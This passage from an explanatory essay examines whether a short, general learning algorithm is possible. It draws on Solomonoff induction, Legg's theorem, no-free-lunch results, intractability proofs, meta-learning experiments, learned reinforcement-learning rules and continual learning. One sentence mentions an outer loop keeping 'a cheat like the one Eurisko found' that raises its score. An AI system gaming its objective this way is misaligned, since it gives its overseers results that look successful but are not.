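To carry out the second step, the learner has to determine which programs will eventually print the data. Some programs run for a billion steps before printing anything, and others never print anything. Turing's work in 1936 implies that no general procedure can distinguish between them. A computer can get closer and closer to Solomonoff's probabilities by running more programs for longer, but it can never calculate how close it is.

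Limiting the length and running time of the programs makes the method computable, but still far too slow to be practical. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of ordinary code. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power for AI, including gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Since every extra bit doubles the number of programs, tenfold growth would let an exhaustive search handle programs 3.3 bits longer each year. At that rate, getting from 100 bits to 1,000 would take about 270 years.

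Practical methods therefore search much smaller sets of patterns. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which many file-compression programs use, finds strings that have occurred before. It can learn to predict some complicated sequences, but it would never detect that a file contains the digits of pi.

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action in 2000 with AIXI, a design that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. AIXI keeps every program that would have produced its past observations and rewards in response to its past actions, again giving shorter programs more weight. It then finds the plan that gives the most reward on average across these programs, takes the first action, and plans again after seeing the result.

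AIXI is incomputable too, and its guarantees are weaker because an agent learns only about the actions it tries, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that with a badly chosen language, AIXI can assign such a high probability to new actions causing permanent disaster that it never tries one, and so never gets the evidence that would correct it.

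### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg showed that no computable method can be both as short as Solomonoff's and nearly as general. Any computable predictor that can learn every sequence with a description of up to $n$ bits must itself have a description of about $n$ bits or more. This holds even if the predictor can use unlimited time, memory and data, and counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

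The proof defeats a given predictor by building a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. It guesses 0, so the next symbol is 1. The result is 101010..., a very simple sequence, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

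The same trick works on any computable predictor. A program that generates the contrary sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to run it and print the opposite of its guess. So for every predictor there is a sequence it never learns, with a description hardly longer than the predictor's own. If a predictor can learn every sequence that can be described in $n$ bits or fewer, its contrary sequence must take more than $n$ bits to describe, so the predictor can't be much shorter than $n$ bits. Adding randomness to the guesses doesn't help, because the contrary program can print whichever symbol the predictor rates less likely. Solomonoff's method avoids this limit only because no program can compute its guesses and print the opposite.

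Legg also describes a predictor that learns everything up to $n$ bits and is only slightly longer than $n$ bits, which shows what the extra code could contain. It runs all the programs of up to $n$ bits side by side, and nearly all of its length is a single number, the count of those programs that go on printing forever. It uses this number to tell when it can stop waiting for the others. The number contains no facts about chemistry and no common sense, and no general procedure can compute it. So although the theorem seems to count against a short learning algorithm, it doesn't describe a large programming job of the kind that Lenat's staff took on with Cyc.

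The troublesome sequences also take an enormous amount of computation to generate. Legg proves that one short predictor of fixed length can learn every sequence that some program can generate while taking fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$-th symbol. By the 200th symbol, this allows about $10^{60}$ steps. If patterns in nature take less computation than that to generate, Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a short program that learns them. Legg's predictor is far too slow to use, though, because it tries every program.

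The trick of building a sequence that contradicts a predictor's every prediction is a more serious problem for learners fast enough to use, because when the predictor is fast, that sequence is also fast to generate. Every practical learner therefore fails on some sequence that is quick to compute and hardly longer to describe than the learner.

But people fail on such sequences too. An ordinary encryption program and its key take up at most a few thousand bytes, and the program can produce a stream of 0s and 1s that nobody can predict without the key. So nobody comes close to learning every sequence that programs up to that length can generate. An opponent who could simulate a person exactly could win every round of a guessing game against them, and we wouldn't conclude that the person failed to understand the world. The standard for this question is a capable adult with time to study, and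 such an adult doesn't meet Legg's condition.

Legg also shows that once $n$ is more than about 1,000, nobody can prove within a given system of mathematics that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to $n$ bits. He concludes that at some point developing very general predictors has to become mainly experimental. That describes modern AI research quite well, although AI research has never depended on a proof of this kind for its successes.

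### No free lunch

In the sealed-box example, the same number of functions fitted the three readings for each of the nineteen possible answers. The *no-free-lunch theorems* extend this result to learning in general. Suppose there are four kinds of berry and a learner has tasted two, both of them safe. An optimist guesses that the other two are also safe, and a pessimist guesses that both are poisonous.

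| The truth about the other two | Optimist's correct guesses | Pessimist's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 2 | 0 |
| Only the third is safe | 1 | 1 |
| Only the fourth is safe | 1 | 1 |
| Both poisonous | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the optimist, the pessimist and someone who guesses by tossing a coin do equally well. In the 1990s Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved more generally that, averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two classes, every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right.

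*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses these theorems to argue that there is no general learning in the abstract, because a learner can be good at some tasks only by being bad at others. Anyone who claims that a system can learn "anything" must therefore be assuming something about which tasks it will meet. That is true, and it rules out a learner with no prior, but it doesn't imply that each subject needs its own learner. People have priors too, and the question here is about learning this world.

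The no free lunch theorems treat every possible world as equally likely, and nearly all of those worlds are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using description length. At most one in about 500,000 random strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more. They prove that if a large set of labels can't be shortened, no model of limited size can predict them appreciably better than guessing. But when they trained networks on real photographs and tables of data, they could use the networks to compress the correct labels well below their original size. That would be almost impossible if the labels were random.

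They then tested whether networks are biased towards simple solutions across domains. In one experiment they turned each row of tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks into a small image, with one pixel per column, and gave the images to a convolutional network. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which is not true of these images. The networks still learned to classify new rows well, and a calculation based on how simple their solutions were accounted for most of their accuracy.

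Goldblum and colleagues also generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as $(2 + i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, somewhat as Solomonoff's method would. It may have learned this preference from the mathematics in its training text, so they then tested copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights and no training. These copies already produced simple repeating patterns far more often than complicated ones, and training made the preference stronger.

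The test of untrained networks matters more for programmer effort, because it suggests that the design already provides some preference for simplicity, without programmers having to add it. But the main test used repeating patterns of ten symbols, which are much simpler than the formulas, and a second test, on sequences of 100 symbols, showed only that the networks' output was simpler on average than random strings. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computing for each input, so it can't carry out some short algorithms. Simplicity for a transformer therefore differs from simplicity in Solomonoff's method, and nobody has shown that the transformer's kind suits every subject people study.

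One of their calculations bears on marginal effort. It shows that a program with enough examples and computing power can choose a learner for each new domain, so a person doesn't have to. Suppose a program tries 100 million learners and picks the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. Even with so many to choose from, there is more than a 99% chance that the winner's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those examples. People would still need to make sure that the list includes a good learner, but this may not take much code. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits in 280 characters.

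### Is it intractable to learn human behaviour?

Even if a short program could behave as people do, finding it from examples might take far too long. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present a proof that it would. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from data and has every advantage:

- The data are perfect, with no errors or bias.
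- The engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that does the job certainly exists, and is small enough to fit in the computer.
- The engineer needs only a small chance of success, and success means choosing human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random guess would.

According to their theorem, no method can do this in reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the situations' descriptions. They conclude that for anything as complex as real life, the work would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They therefore call AI systems that seem human-like "decoys", which must go wrong in a vast number of situations. Dividing the job into parts such as language and vision wouldn't help either, because anyone who could quickly build and combine the parts would have a quick method for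 the whole.

The proof relies on a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be hard. A source produces bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program always gives the correct label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The puzzle is to work out which is true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. Anyone could then use it to solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly. They would feed it the pairs as if they were situations and human responses, then test the resulting program on fresh pairs. If the program did better than chance, a good program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there almost certainly isn't one. But the puzzle has no fast solution, so there can be no such method.

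The argument assumes, as most computer scientists do, that the hardest problems in a large class called NP have no fast solution. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption about how slow the solutions must be. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis, but refuting it wouldn't by itself make these problems tractable in van Rooij's sense.

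Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake elsewhere. The pairs in Hirahara's puzzle can come from almost any source and need not have anything to do with people. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, so it might do this very well and still fail on the puzzle's pairs, in which case it would not help solve the puzzle. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data. Researchers have known something like this since the 1980s.

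Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks computers can already do. Every step of the proof stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", yet networks have been learning to label those photographs since 2012. The proof would also apply to deciding whether the average brightness of an image is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which takes a few lines of code. Learning is also possible when the number of possible situations is enormous. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits, so there are about $2^{1{,}200{,}000}$ possible photographs of that size, and networks learn from a tiny fraction of them.

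This objection defeats the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. To repair it, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that data from this source are hard to learn from. They might look for a part of human behaviour that no learner could pick up, such as the results people get from working through a complicated algorithm on paper. But Guerzhoy notes that learning may become easier if the data include the written steps, and that the task is no longer natural if the data leave out a secret the person used. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible.

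Children also learn to behave like people, in about twenty years and with a brain of limited speed. So at least one kind of learner, with the right prior, can learn human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution needed billions of years to find that prior, and that Dr. Ingenia has to find one too. That worry is reasonable, but their theorem doesn't measure how hard it is to find such a prior.

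### What a learner with limited computation can find

Solomonoff's bound depends only on how short the description of the world is. For a learner that can't try every program, a short description may be no help. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, demonstrate this with rows of black and white cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three colours, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to look at a row of 64 cells and predict it 48 steps later, under three different rules:

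| Rule | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted almost perfectly, and there was little to learn |
| 30 | The model made no progress |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly as it used more computing power |

Solomonoff's method would learn all three rules about equally easily, because each takes only eight bits to specify, but a limited learner can't distinguish the output of rule 30 from noise.

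Finzi and colleagues define this formally. They limit computing time and consider the program within that limit that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data that must still be spelled out. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with the same limit can extract. The rest is random to that learner. They prove that if secure encryption is possible, a short program can produce data that look almost entirely random to every fast learner and contain almost no structure such a learner could use.

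Conversely, a learner with limited computing power may have to learn far more than the shortest description contains. The rules of chess are short, and with unlimited computing power one could work out the best move from them every time. AlphaZero couldn't do that, so it had to learn openings, tactics and the value of pieces, which take up megabytes of weights. A small program produced all of this through computation, without human examples, so a large amount of learned content doesn't by itself imply that somebody had to supply a large amount of knowledge.

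The theory is still far from explaining natural data. Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have an epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, but for a trillion bits that logarithm is only about 40. In experiments, they find much more epiplexity than this in real text and images, and no theorem explains why.

A limited learner can still be useful when it can't work something out. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves that if a fast model learns as well as possible from the output of a secure random-number program, it will assign almost equal probability to every output, treating what it can't compute as chance. People do the same with dice, even though dice follow ordinary physics. This helps explain how learned models can work in a world too complicated to calculate.

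Fortnow also gives an example of a good model that no fast learner can find. Suppose the data consist of scrambled messages, each followed by the original. A model with the secret key in its weights could unscramble every message, but learning the key from examples would mean breaking the cipher.

Some of the brain's innate structure could be like that key, short and easy to use but impossible for one animal to learn in a lifetime. Unlike the key, though, it had to be something evolution could find. A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, so natural selection could never have found one. Whatever evolution built into the brain must have been useful in some partial form along the way. An automated search could therefore also make progress in steps, although it might need an enormous number of them.

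### What the proofs leave open

These results rule out both a practical program that learns every pattern with a short description and a learner with no prior. Matching a human adult requires neither, and none of these theorems sets a minimum length for a program that could do it.

Solomonoff's bound also doesn't show that a short practical program exists. His method needs no extra code for new domains because it has unlimited computation to try everything. A learner with limited computation needs shortcuts, and those might take a lot of work to supply. Cyc's general reasoning procedure was too slow, so its staff wrote more than 1,100 special ones. If different parts of the world need different shortcuts, and a machine can't find them for itself, programmers could again have to write them by hand. But if a few shortcuts work nearly everywhere, as Goldblum's experiments suggest, a short learner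 could be fast enough to use.

To prove either answer, mathematicians would need an exact description of the domains that people learn about. Guerzhoy's objection to van Rooij therefore applies to optimists too, since they can't prove that the real world is easy to learn without first describing it mathematically.

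## Can a system learn how to learn, so that programmers need not supply the methods?

Cyc's staff wrote shortcuts by hand, and meta-learning might spare programmers that work. If a system can find good ways of learning from its own experience, programmers only have to write the machinery that searches for them.

### Sixteen buttons

Suppose a machine has to open puzzle boxes, each with a four-by-four grid of buttons. One button opens the box and the others do nothing. The inner loop presses the buttons in a set order until the box opens. After each box, the outer loop updates that order so that the buttons that have opened the most boxes come first.

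Suppose also that the right button is always in a corner, but nobody has told the machine. It starts with a random order and needs 8.5 presses per box on average. After enough boxes, it has learned to put the four corners first and needs only 2.5, though it still can't tell which corner will open the next box.

If the next box opens with one of the other twelve buttons, the machine wastes four presses on the corners. It needs an average of 10.5 presses in all, two more than with no experience. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes meta-learning as giving a network a prior over tasks. Like any prior, it helps only if the next task resembles the earlier ones.

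Although nobody wrote "try the corners first" into the program, a programmer wrote both loops, and somebody supplied the boxes and a way for the machine to detect when one had opened.

In real systems the outer loop usually adjusts a neural network. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts some early work on trial-and-error learning. In 2018 Houthooft and colleagues had a system learn its own loss function, the formula that measures how badly a network is doing. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) went further, describing a system that learned the whole rule for updating an agent. In the same year, GPT-3 proved able to learn from examples even though nobody had built an outer loop for that purpose.

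### Practice on invented languages

Children learn grammar from far less language than neural networks need. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths tried to narrow the gap by giving a network practice at learning languages. Each language was a simple set of strings, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They wrote a few building blocks, such as "repeat this one or more times", and a program that combined them at random into definitions of languages, usually short ones.

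In each round they copied the network, trained the copy on strings from a new language, and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. Only these weights carried over to the next round.

They tested the result on 56 languages that they had kept out of the practice. An existing symbolic program, which searches for the simplest definition that fits, could learn many of these from ten or fewer examples. The practised network came close to matching it, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples. The practised network took at most two and a half minutes per language, whereas the symbolic program took up to a week.

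The practice also helped a little with English. McCoy and Griffiths trained networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a network is choosing between at each step. With all the text, practice lowered perplexity from 19.75 to 19.67. For a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

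*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) disputes McCoy and Griffiths's view that the network had learned a preference for simple languages. In its experiments, practice on a single language could help as much as practice on 5,000, if that language called for a useful mechanism such as counting. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't develop a counter. So programmers may need far fewer practice tasks than McCoy and Griffiths used, but they have to include one that calls for each mechanism.

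The learned counter was also unreliable. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the practised networks on strings of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As each, the network got a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it could tell where a string should end only in strings with up to 38 As, whereas the symbolic program had found the exact rule and would be right at any length. A hundred times as much training data raised the limit only to 45.

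### Learning "dax" and "fep" from fourteen examples

A child who learns to skip can immediately understand "skip twice". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability to recombine what they know. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether a network could gain it through practice.

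Twenty-five people first studied 14 examples of a made-up language for rows of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" means red and "lug" means blue. "Fep" shows the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The participants then got 80.7% of new instructions right.

The network was a standard transformer with 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each language, it received some examples and a new instruction, and training made the desired answer more likely. They then froze the weights and gave the network the same test as the people. In the best of ten runs, it got 82.4% right when it picked answers at random, weighted by probability, and 100% when it always gave the most probable one.

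The network matched people closely partly because Lake and Baroni put human-like mistakes into its practice answers, at about the rate people made them. The perfect score is better evidence that an ordinary network can learn to combine words it has just encountered.

The same method cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22% on part of an existing test, in which a network sees the word "jump" once by itself and then has to follow instructions such as "jump around right twice". But when the test required longer sequences of actions than the network had practised, it got every one wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning alone won't let a standard network handle kinds of tasks it hasn't practised. The button-pressing machine similarly did badly on boxes that didn't open from a corner.

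### How predicting text produces in-context learning

Lake and Baroni built their practice tasks deliberately, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token of ordinary text, mostly from the internet. Yet when a user gave GPT-3 three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it often translated the fourth. Learning a task this way, from the text a model is given and without any change to its weights, is called *in-context learning*.

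Text prediction leads to this because the internet is full of text whose earlier entries help predict the later ones, such as glossaries, tables, exercises with answers, and programs that define a function and then use it. Many words can follow "Norway", but a model that recognises the pattern in "Peru, Lima; Kenya, Nairobi; Norway," can predict "Oslo". Memorising one of these texts is little help with the next, but the skill of picking up a pattern from earlier entries helps with all of them, so training strengthens the weights that do this. A transformer can manage a simple version by looking back to where the current word last appeared and predicting whatever came after it.

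Reading one document is therefore the inner loop, and training across billions of documents is the outer loop. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives a similar explanation. It adds that size mattered, because GPT-2, with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3, was much worse at learning new tasks from a few examples. The essay also quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team saw a similar effect in systems that learn from rewards. He thought that meta-learning is "something that just happens" when a system has a memory and trains on a series of related tasks.

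This is some of the best evidence that programmers don't have to supply the methods. OpenAI's engineers didn't write a procedure for learning from examples or a collection of practice tasks. Both came from text that people had written for other reasons.

Later models can learn from much more text at once. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages, while several current models accept a million, or about 750,000 words. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes giving the model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Linguists had already documented the language, so nobody had to write anything about it for the model.

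### A learning rule that no person designed

In trial-and-error learning, someone normally has to write a rule for turning experience into better behaviour. DQN, a well-known rule that DeepMind researchers designed for video games, trains a network to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. After each action it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $Q(s', a')$ is the network's estimate for taking action $a'$ in the new situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number such as 0.99 that makes later rewards count slightly less. If an action earns 1 point and the best next action has an estimated value of 10, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$.

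In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues replaced such formulas with a neural network. This *meta-network* takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and sets the targets towards which the agent should change. At first the meta-network has random weights, so its targets are useless. DeepMind ran a large population of agents, each in its own game, all learning from the same meta-network. The researchers calculated how changing the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, adjusted it to increase them, and repeated the process.

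The agents also made extra predictions with no assigned meaning, which the meta-network could learn to use. Some of these predictions came to track upcoming events, such as large rewards, that standard rules don't predict separately.

The team first trained a rule on 57 Atari games, then another, Disco103, on 103 games and game-like tasks. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks, including games not used in training. Performance improved as they added more varied games. The rules also worked for larger agents than those used in training.

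Later tests of Disco103 in different settings gave mixed results. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents on six tasks and compared them with agents trained by DQN:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

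Higher scores are better, so the older, hand-designed rule won on four of the six tasks. The last four tasks are Atari games of the kind Disco103 was trained on, but Gaspard's agents saw the console's memory instead of the screen, had much smaller networks, and got far less practice. The comparison is weak evidence of how well Disco103 performs at its best, but it suggests that a learned rule can depend on details of its training that nobody intended as limits.

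Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on agents that had to work with a partner that was also learning, a situation not included in Disco103's own training. In a cooking game, agents trained by a standard hand-designed method scored 18.5 with their usual partner but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In short runs of a navigation task, however, a team using Disco103 improved while the agent Disco103 trained got slightly worse. Luo and Li measured that agent's performance by pairing it with an untrained partner.

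### Learning after release

People keep learning on the job, while most language models stop changing once a company releases them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, then trains, tests and releases a new version.

One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. A network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so training it only on new material can destroy what it knew before. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied methods for avoiding this at the engineering company Bosch, which introduced 25 product configurations over five years and couldn't keep all of its old sensor data. The methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives, including the use of a separate model for each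 configuration. These measures cover maintenance costs, so they don't show how much programming each new configuration took.

For language models, a simpler approach is to leave the weights unchanged and let the model keep notes. When its context fills up, it writes a summary and continues from that. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, but notes that models differ in how well they judge what matters. Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it.

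Byrnes doubts that notes can be enough. In the discussion of his March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it would fail on hard questions that go beyond the books. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to interpret everything before it produces the next token. Any notes it writes are more text to interpret within the same number of layers. A student might need weeks to learn the subject, but her brain changes as she studies, so she can come to understand easily a sentence that baffled her at first.

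Another researcher in the discussion replied that each new token carries results from the last layer back to the first. A model could therefore write an explanation of matrices suited to how it processes text, then build on that, and developers could reward it for doing this well. The Kalamang result gives this reply some support, but a translator can rely mostly on concepts it already has. Nobody had run Byrnes's experiment when he proposed it, and it would be worth running.

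Other researchers want to change the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that practical ways to do this may be closer than people assume. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small change to a language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't think Doc-to-LoRA counts as real continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. In July of that year, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) still treated continual learning as the next question for the field.

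The amount of programming needed depends mainly on whether the system can become good at linear algebra, or at running a restaurant, without engineers preparing it for each one. Whether it stores new knowledge in notes or in weights makes little difference, because the code that saves notes or runs further training can be short and is the same for every subject.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

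In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposed handing nearly all of the design work to an outer loop. He described the usual approach as finding the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then somehow combining them. His deliberately incomplete list of possible blocks has nearly sixty entries, from convolution to causal reasoning. Even if researchers found them all, he thought combining them might take a project like the Apollo programme, because a version of one block that works well with some blocks may fail with others.

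Clune's alternative is an *AI-generating algorithm*, which starts simple and produces the rest itself. It would need to generate three things:

| What it would generate | Human work this would replace |
|---|---|
| Network architectures | Inventing parts such as convolution and deciding how to connect them |
| Learning algorithms | Designing update rules, ways of exploring, and settings such as learning rates |
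| Learning environments | Making games and exercises, and putting them in a useful order |

When Clune wrote, automated searches had recently found networks that beat human designs at recognising images, so he expected learned architectures to keep replacing hand-made ones. They have not replaced the transformer, the most important architecture, which people designed and which is still the basis of most leading models. Disco103 is better evidence for his view of learning algorithms.

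Clune thought generating environments would be the hardest part. It could also save the most money, because laboratories pay so much for practice tasks. Gaspard tried a very cheap method. Each of his games was a neural network with random weights that computed the next state from the current state and the player's action. Other random networks determined the rewards. He kept sixteen games in which a standard algorithm could learn to do better than simple repeated patterns of actions, and trained a new learning rule on them instead of on DeepMind's 103 human-designed games.

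The trained rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 games Gaspard tested, including the six in the table above. So an agent can learn something about how to learn from games that no person designed individually. But DQN beat the trained rule on all six games in the table. Gaspard trained only one rule, with far less computation than DeepMind used, so his result doesn't show how well the method could eventually work.

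Clune based his proposal on the trend in machine learning for learned solutions to replace hand-designed ones. He was also optimistic because evolution, a very simple algorithm, had already produced the human mind. He accepted that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and that people might still have to supply some basics, such as the types of neuron.

### Has the work only moved?

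In every one of these experiments, people stopped writing one thing but still supplied another:

| Experiment | What the outer loop produced | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and Griffiths | Starting weights | Building blocks for the practice languages |
| Lake and Baroni | A way of using examples | A generator of languages with correct answers |
| GPT-3 | A way of using examples, and a great many facts | Text written for other purposes |
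| Oh and colleagues | A learning rule | 103 games with scores |
| Gaspard | A learning rule | A recipe for random games, and an algorithm to select them |

People also had to choose what the outer loop should improve. This can be harder than it looks, because an outer loop will keep whatever raises the score, even a cheat like the one Eurisko found.

Writing practice tasks instead of methods can still reduce programmers' work. Lake and Baroni wrote one generator that produced 100,000 practice languages. In the formula for total effort, the generator belongs to $F$, and each new language within its range adds nothing. Tasks outside that range add marginal effort. Their network failed on longer sequences, for example, so programmers would have to extend the generator to cover them. If every subject needs its own extension, programmers will still have to write practice tasks for each subject.

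So far, learned methods have mostly carried over to similar tasks and worked less reliably on distant ones. Practice on strings of letters helped only slightly with English. Disco103 did well on new games with agents like those it was designed for and less consistently elsewhere. GPT-3 had the advantage of practicing on almost everything people write about, so few requests were completely unlike anything in its training. Broad enough training could make unfamiliar tasks rare without solving the problem of how to handle them.

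Evolution's outer loop did much better, since it produced brains that can learn algebra even though it never selected for skill at algebra. Nobody knows which features of evolution's tasks were responsible, so programmers can't yet copy them.

Adding another loop to choose the practice tasks wouldn't remove the need for human choices either, since that loop would need its own goal and prior. But the outermost loop could be a very short program. Evolution, for example, copies organisms with occasional errors, and some of them survive to reproduce. However, such a simple loop needs a lot of computation.

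### Paying with computation

According to Gaspard, training Disco103 took 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores for 60 hours. Google has charged outside customers roughly a dollar per core-hour for that type of processor, so at that rate the training would cost about $123,000. That is probably less than the cost of employing one experienced AI researcher for a year.

Having a system learn the rule saved very few lines of code, because a hand-designed rule such as DQN is short. It could save effort in discovering rules, which took people years of trial and error. But DeepMind's engineers had to build a system that could run hundreds of agents at once and calculate how each change to the rule affected them. They can reuse that system with more games. The $123,000 figure leaves out any failed attempts.

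*The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million in 2020, one-fortieth of what Cyc cost. The same training gave GPT-3 both its knowledge of facts and its ability to learn from examples, so the cost can't be divided between them.

The experience required grows quickly as the inner loop gets longer. Each of DeepMind's agents ran for between 20 million and 200 million steps. Suppose an outer loop needed 10,000 trials to improve the way a learner studies over twenty years. Those trials would add up to 200,000 years of experience. Computers can run simulations much faster than real time, but this would help only if someone had a simulation good enough for twenty years of learning.

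Researchers can save computation by judging each learner early, but early results can mislead. With Gaspard's learned rule, agents on the Acrobot task failed almost every time after 500,000 steps, yet four out of five had learned to reach the goal by 4 million. An outer loop that tested them only at 500,000 steps would have had almost no successes to select from. Text gives language models billions of short inner loops, each no longer than a document. This may be why they can learn a pattern from a few lines, while learning from months of experience has proved much harder.

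## Is the world too complicated for one learning algorithm?

A system that learns its own methods could still fail if the world kept producing new kinds of problems. In 2025 Kaarel Hänni, who writes about how to make advanced AI safe, argued in a series of online notes that nobody will ever come close to a complete account of how to think. Steven Byrnes replied that programmers don't need one, because a fixed learning algorithm can find the rest.

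### Infinite endeavours

Hänni calls an endeavour *infinite* if, however much progress people make, more always remains than they have made so far. He counts only progress on something new or difficult, so pressing a button a million times doesn't qualify. He compares making progress to collecting pieces of different weights. As with the effort for each new domain, an endless series of pieces can have a limited total weight if the pieces get lighter fast enough. The collector can then get close to finishing, so the series is infinite in Hänni's sense only if its total weight has no limit.

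His examples of infinite endeavours include mathematics, inventing technology, writing novels and being funny. Proving a typical conjecture is a finite endeavour, and so is coming up with anything people have already thought of. He accepts that the answer depends on how one measures progress. A commenter illustrated this with an endless series of equally original puzzles, each worth half as many points as the one before. Nobody could solve most of the puzzles, but a player could get nearly all the points by solving the first ten.

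Hänni thinks that understanding thinking is infinite too. He starts from the premise that there will always be important things left to discover in mathematics. Mathematicians think with new concepts as well as about them. Someone who knows linear algebra well sees a problem in terms of vectors from the start, while a beginner has to translate it into something more familiar. So if there is always more mathematics to discover, there are always more ways to do mathematics. People use much the same kind of thinking elsewhere, so he concludes that there must be endless ways to think. The weakest step is the premise about mathematics, and Hänni says he is far from content with his defence of it.

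He also doubts that any system could do impressive mathematics just by filling a fixed structure that people understand with content. Either the system would need more computation than would fit in the galaxy to get anywhere, or it would reorganise its own thinking so thoroughly that knowing its original structure would explain very little.

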